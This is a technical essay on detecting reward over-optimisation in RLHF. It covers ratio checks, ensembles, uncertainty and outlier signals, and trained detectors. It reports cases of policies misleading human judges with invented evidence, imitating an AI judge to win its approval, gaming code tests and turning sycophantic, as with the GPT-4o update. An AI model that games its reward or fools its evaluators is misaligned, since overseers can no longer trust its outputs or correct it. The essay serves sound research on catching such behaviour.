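A trainer can compare actual with predicted improvement by asking people to judge successive checkpoints. This shows whether the latest stretch of training helped, without relying on the worst-case assumptions behind a distance-based guarantee. But the check needs far more judgements near the peak in true reward than at the start of training, and responses that the reward model scores too highly may mislead people too.

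### The ratio for a policy

For a policy, a step runs from one checkpoint to the next, and the actual-to-predicted ratio is

$$\frac{\log\big(W/(1-W)\big)}{\hat R_{\text{new}} - \hat R_{\text{old}}}.$$

Here $W$ is the share of fresh comparisons in which people prefer the new checkpoint's response, and $\hat R$ is a checkpoint's average proxy reward on the same prompts, before any KL penalty. The Bradley-Terry formula puts the two on one scale by treating a difference in reward as the log-odds of winning. If the proxy reward rises by 0.6, the new checkpoint should win about 65% of comparisons. If it wins only 61%, the actual gain is 0.45 and the ratio is 0.75.

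Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic compared predicted with actual improvement in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked to two snapshots of a policy at once and chose the better response at each turn. The reward model had predicted significantly more improvement than their choices showed.

Over-optimisation explained only part of that gap. A significant share arose because the predictions came from single responses added to existing conversations, whereas the snapshots had written every turn in the crowdworkers' conversations. A trainer should therefore measure actual and predicted improvement on the same prompts. Predicted gains also may not be additive. If the reward model correctly puts A ahead of B by 2 and B ahead of C by 2, A's real lead over C may still be less than 4.

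### Why the ratio has to cover one step at a time

Suppose, for illustration, that the true reward is $d(1-0.2d)$ and the proxy reward is $1.2d$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The true reward follows the best-of-n law from Gao and colleagues. A linear proxy reward is also realistic, since Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to $d$ for much of their training. Each step adds 0.5 to $d$, so the reward model always predicts a gain of 0.6.

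| $d$ after the step | True reward | Gain from the step | Step ratio | Ratio from the start | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 160 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 260 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 510 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1,400 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 12,500 |
| 3.0 | 1.20 | −0.05 | −0.08 | 0.33 | 12,500 |
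| 3.5 | 1.05 | −0.15 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1,400 |
| 4.0 | 0.80 | −0.25 | −0.42 | 0.17 | 510 |
| 4.5 | 0.45 | −0.35 | −0.58 | 0.08 | 260 |

The step ratio drops to 0.08 on the step that reaches the peak, just below 0.10, a typical threshold for accepting a step. The ratio measured from the start is still 0.42 there because it includes the large early gains. It doesn't fall below 0.10 until $d$ is about 4.4, when more than half of the gain has been lost. In KL divergence, the peak is at 6.25 nats, and the ratio measured from the start crosses the threshold at about 19 nats.

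### How many comparisons the check needs

The last column of the table assumes that the trainer wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. With $n$ comparisons between closely matched checkpoints, the standard error of the win rate is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The true win rate $p$ must then be $1.96+0.84=2.8$ standard errors away from a half, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{1.96}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

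A gain of 0.45 corresponds to a win rate of 61.1% and takes about 160 comparisons to detect. A gain of 0.05 corresponds to 51.2% and takes about 12,500. For scale, InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the rewards in every pair of responses differ by exactly the average gain. In practice some responses are much better than others, which moves the win rate closer to a half. If rewards under each checkpoint vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the step to the peak needs about 24,000 comparisons.

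Deciding whether the ratio is above or below a threshold can be even harder. To tell a ratio of 0.083 from one of 0.10, the trainer has to distinguish a gain of 0.05 from one of 0.06, which takes over 300,000 comparisons.

Comparing every checkpoint with the reference policy would make the problem worse. The trainer would have to find the difference between two large gains, 1.20 and 1.25, each with its own sampling error. Detecting that difference would take about 36,000 comparisons for each of the two checkpoints.

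Finding out that the reward model's predictions have become too high takes far fewer comparisons. On the step to the peak, the reward model predicts a win rate of 65% and the true rate is 51%. About 100 comparisons would usually reveal that discrepancy, and about 500 would show that the ratio of actual to predicted improvement was below a half. Stopping a little early loses little true reward on this curve, because the step from $d=2$ to the peak adds only 0.05 to a true reward of 1.20.

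However, a low ratio doesn't prove that the peak is near. If a reward model overestimates every gain by the same factor, the ratio could stay at 0.4 throughout a run while true quality keeps rising. A steady fall in the ratio is better evidence, but some of the fall could come from the scale of the scores, since Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less well calibrated at high scores.

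### What trust-region methods do about noise

The same difficulty arises when optimising noisy functions. In one example from *A Trust Region Method for the Optimization of Noisy Functions*, the first step should lower the function by about 0.02, but each measured value can be wrong by up to 0.1. The classical method's ratio of actual to predicted improvement fluctuated wildly, and the method almost stopped making progress.

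The paper's remedy adds the same allowance to both halves of the ratio. With its usual settings, and writing $\epsilon_f$ for the largest error in a measured value, the relaxed ratio is

$$\frac{\text{measured gain} + 4\epsilon_f}{\text{predicted gain} + 4\epsilon_f}.$$

On a very short step, the true and predicted gains are both close to zero. The errors at the two points can lower the measured gain by at most $2\epsilon_f$, so the ratio can't be much below a half. The method enlarges its trust region when the ratio exceeds a half. The paper proves that a region that has become too small will grow again, provided the measured gradient is large enough compared with the noise.

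Errors in a win rate have no fixed limit, but two standard errors can be used as an approximate one. With 1,000 comparisons per check, the standard error of the measured gain is about 0.063, so setting $\epsilon_f$ to two standard errors makes the allowance, $2\epsilon_f$, about 0.25. If the measured gains equalled the true ones, the relaxed ratio would be 0.35 on the step to the peak, then 0.24, 0.12 and 0 on the next three. With an acceptance threshold of 0.1, the method would accept two steps that lower the true reward by a total of 0.2 before rejecting one. The relaxed test therefore avoids stopping because of noise, but it also accepts small losses.

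The same change works for problems with equality constraints. *A Trust-Region Algorithm for Noisy Equality Constrained Optimization* (2024) finds that only the ratio test needs protection from noise, while the rule for updating the penalty weight can stay as it is. It also describes runs where the ordinary method did well and the region shrank after the method had got as close to the solution as the noise allowed, so stopping was right. If the region shrinks earlier, it can prevent the method from getting that close.

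Another approach is to reduce the noise by taking more samples. *Stochastic Optimization Using a Trust-Region Method and Random Models* (Chen, Menickelly and Scheinberg, 2015) requires the estimated values at the current and proposed points to usually be accurate to within a constant times the square of the radius. Each halving of the radius therefore cuts the allowed error to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many samples.

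On the illustrative curve, a step of length $h$ that ends at the peak raises the true reward by $0.2h^2$. Halving the last step from 0.5 to 0.25 therefore cuts its gain from 0.05 to 0.0125 and raises the number of comparisons needed sixteenfold, to about 200,000. *Trust-Region Sequential Quadratic Programming for Stochastic Optimization with Random Models* uses a more flexible accuracy condition, which may need fewer samples once the radius is small.

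A fixed labelling budget therefore limits how small a useful step can be. With 1,000 comparisons per check, a trainer can reliably detect a gain of about 0.18 or more. At the start of the example, a step of about 0.18 in $d$ produces a gain that large. No step from $d=2$ can, because the true reward there is only 0.05 below its peak. Shrinking the radius at that point would make the test less informative, so the trainer has to collect more labels or stop.

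### A second reward model

Because fresh human comparisons are slow and expensive, Bai and colleagues also tried splitting their existing comparisons into two halves and training a separate reward model on each. They optimised policies against the "train" model and used the "test" model only to score the results. A trainer could calculate a step ratio by dividing the gain on the test model by the gain on the train model.

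The two models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the test model scored the policy lower than the train model did. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies and test models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, and larger test models were better at distinguishing between policies.

Scoring with a second model is quick, so sampling noise is much less of a problem. But Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may fail in the same way. If the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer long answers, both models would learn that preference, and the test model would give high scores to a policy that exploited it. The method is better at finding errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half of the data. Splitting the data also leaves each reward model with fewer comparisons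 to learn from.

### Scores on other tasks

Scores on separate evaluation tasks could also provide the check. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared hardware. The rule stops a job after its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. It uses only the direction of each change, so evaluation scores and rewards don't need to share a scale.

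In a simulation where 60% of the RLHF jobs over-optimised and the rest kept improving, the rule caught 99% of the over-optimising jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of the jobs it stopped, 98% were over-optimising. A rule that stopped jobs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38%, because the loss levelled off at about the same time in both kinds of job.

Noisier evaluations made the rule less reliable. When the standard deviation of the noise was 0.05, the rule caught 89% of over-optimising jobs and stopped 7% of healthy ones. At 0.12, it caught 70% and stopped 14%. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

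All of these jobs had artificial training curves. Zhang and colleagues based the over-optimising curves on the results of Gao and colleagues, and gave the healthy jobs scores that rose throughout, apart from noise. Real jobs may level off instead. If successive scores then differ only by independent noise, any three in a row have a one-in-six chance of falling twice. Stopping such a job may do little harm, but the rule would detect over-optimisation less accurately than it did in the simulation. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing evidence is tests on real training records.

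### AI judges

A language model can compare thousands of responses quickly, which would solve the problem of sample size if its judgements were good enough. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) checked a language-model judge against three people, who rated the harmfulness of 150 responses. The judge's ranking agreed with the human raters (average correlation 0.83) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.82). But the judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than the people did, so the paper uses it to track changes in harmfulness during training, not to measure absolute levels.

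A step ratio also needs only the changes in score between checkpoints. A judge that underrates harm by the same amount at every checkpoint would therefore not distort the ratio, because the error would cancel, but an error that grows as the policy learns what the judge scores highly would.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of growth at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of training. The reward rose while accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The trained model had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and after 30% of training these appeared in about 90% of its responses. Over the run, the judge's written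 assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic, which argued that each solution was wrong. The judge read this argument before deciding, and it stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't decline afterwards, whereas without a critic it had peaked at 72.6% and then fallen. Training with the correct answers gave a peak of 77.3%. But in early trials, critics without a word limit won almost every debate by writing at length, so the judge needed protection from the critic too. Mathematical claims are also easier to check than most claims in open-ended tasks.

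*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests 200 answers every 10 training steps to separate a judge's original errors from those that a policy learns to exploit. It counts the wrong answers of a particular type that the judge accepts, then subtracts the count taken before training. One judge was designed to accept any answer that lacked the required box around the final result. One policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited the flaw. A flaw in a judge can therefore stay harmless for a long time, and passing the check at one checkpoint gives little assurance about the next.

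Simulations often don't test whether the final judge is right. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one "gold-standard" judge both to label the training data for other judges and to evaluate the resulting policies. This makes the experiment consistent, but it treats the gold-standard judge's scores as true quality even when they are wrong.

### When people are fooled too

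Human judges can also become less accurate as training proceeds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew the correct results, so they could measure how often the judges were wrong.

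| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. A ratio based on these judgements would still have indicated a real gain, and collecting more judgements would only have made the trainer more confident in that result.

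The judges weren't simply making less effort, since they used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but the judge found a fault only in the untrained model's program.

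When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on the correct results, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem. The time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead, and careful experts might have done better. But a trainer who needs thousands of comparisons at every checkpoint is likely to impose similar limits.

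The noisy trust-region methods don't solve this problem. Chen and colleagues allow some measurements to be wrong by any amount, provided the probability of such an error is low enough at every iteration, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. With plausible constants, their theory holds if the model and the measured values are each accurate about 95% of the time. But a policy that has learned to mislead its judges produces errors in the same direction at every later checkpoint, and averaging more judgements doesn't remove them.

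Where some answers are known, the trainer can test the judges as well as the policy. In the first row of the table, false approvals rise from 41% to 65%. Having the judges assess about 65 known wrong answers from each checkpoint would usually be enough to detect a rise that large. Tasks without known answers need slower, more careful judgement of a small sample, which brings back sampling noise.

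The same trouble can arise outside an experiment. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

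Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval had helped shape both the reward and the test, so a preference for agreeable answers could raise both.

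The problem was clear after two days of wider use, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour, even when user tests look good.

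## Which warning signs need no new labels?

Human judgements of each checkpoint are slow to collect, but a trainer can calculate some warning signs from the reward model and the policy's responses alone. KL divergence and the proxy's gradient norm are two examples, while recent detectors use the models' internals, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### The reward model's own confidence

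For a pair of responses, a reward model's confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability it gives to the one it scores higher. If the model is well calibrated, it picks the right response 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, for example. If it stayed well calibrated on new kinds of response, its confidence would fall when its accuracy fell, and a trainer could watch for the drop in confidence.

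In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an open reward model on human comparisons of English summaries. They then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
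|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did more harm than unfamiliar prompts. That is bad news for RLHF, which changes the responses.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words. When the responses were lightly scrambled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident just outside its training data. Confidence fell to match accuracy only when the text was badly scrambled. They don't claim that scrambled words resemble any real change in responses, but the translations gave results much like mild scrambling. A policy in training probably reaches this overconfident region first, so a fall in confidence may come too late to be useful.

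They also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs with an energy score, $-\log(e^{r_0}+e^{r_1})$, where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the two rewards. The score is high when both rewards are low, and they took a high score as a sign that the pair was unfamiliar. On translated responses, an unfamiliar pair scored higher than a familiar one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified about 71% of the other.

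The energy score would probably be worse at detecting over-optimisation. If both rewards in a pair rise from 1 to 4, the score falls from −1.7 to −4.7, so the pair looks more familiar. Training a policy for high proxy reward lowers the score in the same way.

### Disagreement among several reward models

A trainer can also train several reward models and check whether they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining their scores:

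- Mean scoring takes the average.
- Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score.
- Variance-penalised scoring takes the average minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

Suppose that five models all score response A at 1, while four of them score response B at 0.5 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 4. The mean is higher for B (1.2 against 1), so training on the mean would reward the policy for exploiting the fifth model's mistake. Worst-case scoring ranks A higher (1 against 0.5), and so does variance-penalised scoring with $\lambda=0.5$ (1 against 0.22).

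Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment using open models, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons, each model with a different random seed. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree.

The experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. With clean labels, all three methods raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model, and none over-optimised. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but mean scoring over-optimised.

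Under PPO, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Random label flips are a fairly easy test for an ensemble, because they don't teach every model to overrate the same feature, as labels from human annotators might. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model.

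The resulting models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Models that shared a pretrained base tended to overrate the same responses.

Ensembles whose members had different pretrained bases therefore worked better. In best-of-n sampling on a summarisation task, a still larger reward model preferred the summaries chosen by the largest reward models to the supervised policy's 90.0% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble sharing one base and 85.3% with a single model. But pretraining several bases is expensive, and the members of most ensembles share one.

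Even the ensembles with different bases shared errors. In the human comparisons for an assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After RLHF against the ensemble, about half the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. In a separate task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

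All the ensemble members gave these changes higher scores. If every member scores lists 2 points too high, the average rises by 2 points and the variance doesn't change. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Disagreement between reward models can also be an artefact of their arbitrary zero points. Two models can agree on every comparison and still give very different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that differences in scale can also look like uncertainty.

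Running several large reward models takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead puts three scoring layers on one shared network, a design that reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. But all three layers may share that network's errors.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from the embedding alone. For a response with embedding $e$, the estimate is

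$$U = b\sqrt{e^T M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^T,$$

where the sum covers every response in the training comparisons. The number $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ is the same for every response.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, $\lambda=1$, and 100 training responses lie at $(1,0)$ and one at $(0,1)$. Then $M$ has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. A new response at $(1,0)$ has an uncertainty of $0.10b$, and one at $(0,1)$ has an uncertainty of $0.71b$. The trainer inverts $M$ once, so each new response needs little extra computation.

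Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the reward error is at most $U$ plus a constant with high probability. The signal leaves out the constant, so it covers uncertainty in the last layer's weights but not flaws in the embeddings. $M$ also contains no record of which responses people preferred, so the same responses would still look uncertain if every annotator had mistaken length for quality.

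In a test with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, $U$ generally rose during PPO as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. Three 3-billion-parameter reward models, similar in total size to the single 7-billion-parameter one, tracked the gap less well, especially for summaries, and using five didn't fix this. Any quantity that rises steadily during training will correlate with a widening gap, so the test doesn't show that $U$ can locate the peak in true reward.

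Distance and disagreement don't always increase together either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) trained three policies with DPO, each with a different penalty for leaving the reference policy. With stronger penalties, the responses were closer to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed about them more. This is weak evidence, since there were only three policies and some of the reported numbers are inconsistent.

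Some reward models predict a range of scores instead of a single one. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, attributes the width of that range to ambiguity in people's judgements. A wide range for a poem may therefore mean only that tastes differ. Bayesian reward models instead estimate uncertainty about their own weights.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) sets its ranges with a held-out sample from the training distribution and acknowledges that they may become unreliable if the policy moves far from that distribution. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several uncertainty methods but deliberately leaves out PPO and DPO training, so a method could do well in that comparison and still fail to warn of over-optimisation.

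### Outliers in a compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual responses in a representation designed to keep only what predicts people's preferences. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the reward from those. Let $X$ be the responses in a comparison, $S$ their compressed versions and $Y$ people's choice. Training aims to maximise

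$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards information that predicts the choice. The second penalises everything else, and a larger $\beta$ compresses more. To limit the information, InfoRM adds random noise to the compressed numbers and penalises them for departing from a standard normal distribution.

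In the experiments, policies trained against InfoRM wrote shorter answers than those trained against an ordinary reward model. But the bottleneck won't reliably remove annotators' biases. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, so InfoRM may keep that information.

To detect outliers, Miao and colleagues compress a set of responses from the supervised model and record their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For each response from the trained policy, with compressed version $s$, they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance:

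$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

This measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Moving one unit along the first gives $D^2=1$, while the same move along the second gives $D^2=100$.

If the supervised model's compressed responses are roughly normal, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coordinates. The test flags a response if the probability of a distance at least that large is below 1% under this distribution. The cutoff for $D^2$ is 9.2 with two coordinates and about 168 with 128 coordinates, where the average $D^2$ is 128. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that the test flags.

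$D$ is closely related to the single-model uncertainty $U$. The main differences are that $D$ starts from the supervised model's average response instead of from zero, and uses that model's responses instead of the training comparisons. Miao and colleagues show that subtracting a multiple of $D$ from the reward guards against the worst plausible last-layer weights.

The tests used fifteen datasets and four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled a response as reward hacking if it was repetitive, overcautious or off topic. The responses it labelled this way were consistently outliers, while the trained policies' other responses stayed close to those of the supervised model. During training with an ordinary reward model, MOP was low at first and then rose sharply.

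Miao and colleagues used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B with an ordinary reward model. Early stopping substantially raised the policy's win rate on two datasets and worked better than a KL penalty.

The method needs an InfoRM model's representation, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation didn't reliably indicate reward hacking. Another reward model can still supply the rewards during training. GPT-4's criteria covered only fairly obvious faults, so the tests don't show whether MOP would catch a fluent, relevant answer that was flattering or wrong.

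### Detectors trained on examples of exploitation

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector, the Auditor, against a policy, the Hacker, that is trained to evade it while scoring highly on a fixed reward model. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good.

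The Auditor's bad examples are Hacker responses that score higher than the response people preferred, but differ from the rejected response in an unusual direction. Later, during ordinary RLHF, the trainer multiplies each reward by a power of the Auditor's probability. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Method | Sycophantic answers | Code tasks gamed | Summary length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
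| Supervised model | 34.1% | 3.8% | 142 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 56.9% | 341 |
| PPO with an averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% | 219 |
| PPO with InfoRM | 43.7% | 36.1% | 206 |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 157 |

Among the policies trained with PPO, the one trained with the Auditor did best on all three measures, and an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped against others. But the comparison isn't quite even, because Beigi and colleagues checked the Auditor's good examples against the correct results for each task, and the ensemble used mean scoring, the only method that over-optimised with noisy labels in the best-of-n tests.

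Other detectors examine the policy. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studied models trained to write code for tests that the models could exploit. It scored how well a model could tell whether code was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it and reason about the difference. This ability grew before sustained exploitation began. While exploitation was still rare, the score predicted when it would take hold and how severe it would be. The experiments used code tests, so it isn't clear that the same warning would appear with a learned reward model.

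*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its detector on activations from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. Training the detector this way requires examples of known exploits.

A trainer can also use a detector as a penalty. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a model solving number puzzles could cheat by peeking. Penalising an internal sign of this nearly stopped the cheating within about ten updates, and honest solving reached at least 96%. But training then optimises against the detector as well as the reward model. A low reading could mean the policy has stopped cheating or the detector now misses it, so the trainer needs a separate check for cheating.

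### What the signals have in common

| Signal | What it measures | Cost | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or energy score | The reward model's doubt, or how low its scores are | Almost none | Close calls between good answers | Overconfident errors near the training data |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between reward models | Several models to train and run | Different zeros or scales | Errors that all the models share |
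| Single-model uncertainty | Distance from the training comparisons | One matrix inversion, then very little | Good answers of a new kind | Biased labels and flawed embeddings |
| MOP | Distance from the supervised model's responses | A specially trained reward model | Good answers the supervised model rarely gives | Bad answers that look ordinary |
| Trained detector | Similarity to known exploits | Examples or adversarial training | Good answers that resemble exploits | New kinds of exploit |

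The first four signals measure distance or uncertainty, not reward error. Suppose a policy starts answering half of all questions with lists, which one group of people likes and another finds irritating. Lists were rare in the original comparisons, and both groups would have made the same choices there. Training on either group's choices would therefore produce the same reward model, the same policy and the same values for all four signals, even though the true reward rises for one group and falls for the other.

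The trained detectors can use additional information about correct results, but only for the kinds of response in their examples.

The hardest mistakes to detect are those that all the reward models make with high confidence. If every model has learned that lists are good, they will all give lists high scores, so neither low scores nor disagreement will reveal the mistake.

### When a real improvement looks suspicious

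These signals can also reject good policies, much as the Maratos effect makes SQP reject steps that would bring it far closer to the solution. A policy that has really improved may give answers that the supervised model almost never gave, and an outlier test can flag them.

Suppose one compressed coordinate measures how thoroughly an answer explains its reasoning, and the supervised model's answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on it. With 128 coordinates, if training moves this mean to 3 and changes nothing else, the share of answers that the 1% test flags rises only from 1% to about 4%. If training moves the mean to 7, the test flags about two thirds. These shares are the same whether the extra explanation is useful or just padding.

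False alarms of this kind seem to have been uncommon in Miao and colleagues' experiments, since the responses that GPT-4 labelled normal stayed near the supervised model's. But those policies were trained to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversations. A policy that learned to solve problems the supervised model nearly always failed would have to move further from that model's responses.

When SQP would reject a good step, a second-order correction can often make it acceptable, and evaluating the true functions again can confirm the improvement. The equivalent check for a policy is to have people judge some of the flagged responses. The trainer should compare these with unflagged responses of similar length and proxy reward, because the signal may only be detecting long answers.

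## After a failed check, should the step shrink or the reward model be retrained?

A trust-region SQP method shortens a step that fails its test and rebuilds its quadratic model only after a step passes. A trainer whose check fails can go back to an earlier checkpoint, tighten the KL limit, move the reference policy or retrain the reward model, but only retraining can correct the reward model's errors.

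### Rolling back and tightening the limit

Rolling back recovers the lost quality. But if the trainer restarts from the same checkpoint with the same reward model and limit, the policy will probably go wrong in the same way.

Tightening the KL limit helps if the policy went too far. In the illustrative example used earlier, the true reward is $d(1-0.2d)$ and the proxy reward is $1.2d$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy settles at $d=0.6/\beta$, where $1.2d-\beta d^2$ is highest.

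| Penalty $\beta$ | Where the policy settles ($d$) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.24 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.16 | 3.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.12 | 5 | 0 |

Raising the penalty $\beta$ from 0.12 to 0.24 increases the true reward from zero to 1.25, the maximum for any penalty with this reward model.

If a shorter step from the last good checkpoint passes the check, the first step was too long. If shorter steps keep failing, the reward model's gradient is probably wrong near that checkpoint, and shrinking the step further won't help. Testing shorter steps also takes many more human comparisons. Derivative-free trust-region methods shrink the region only after certifying that the model is accurate enough there. A trainer can rarely certify a reward model, so this rule usually favours retraining first.

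### Moving the reference policy

A reference reset makes the current policy the new reference, so the KL penalty restarts from zero. SQP rebuilds its model whenever it moves the centre of its trust region, but a reference reset keeps the old reward model. The penalty may then hold the policy close to responses on which nobody has checked that model.

Resets also remove any fixed limit on the total distance. Each round that reaches its optimum multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ again and then rescales. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that $k$ rounds therefore have the same optimum as one run with a penalty of $\beta/k$.

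On the illustrative curve, each of four rounds with $\beta=0.48$ would end at the next row of the table. The second round reaches the peak, the third loses part of the gain and the fourth loses the rest. Similarly, with $\beta=0.1$, a response that the reward model overrates by 0.5 becomes 148 times too likely after one round and about 3.3 million times too likely after three.

Despite this risk, resets worked well in experiments on summarising Reddit posts. The table gives the share of summaries that a gold reward model scored higher than the reference summaries.

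| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

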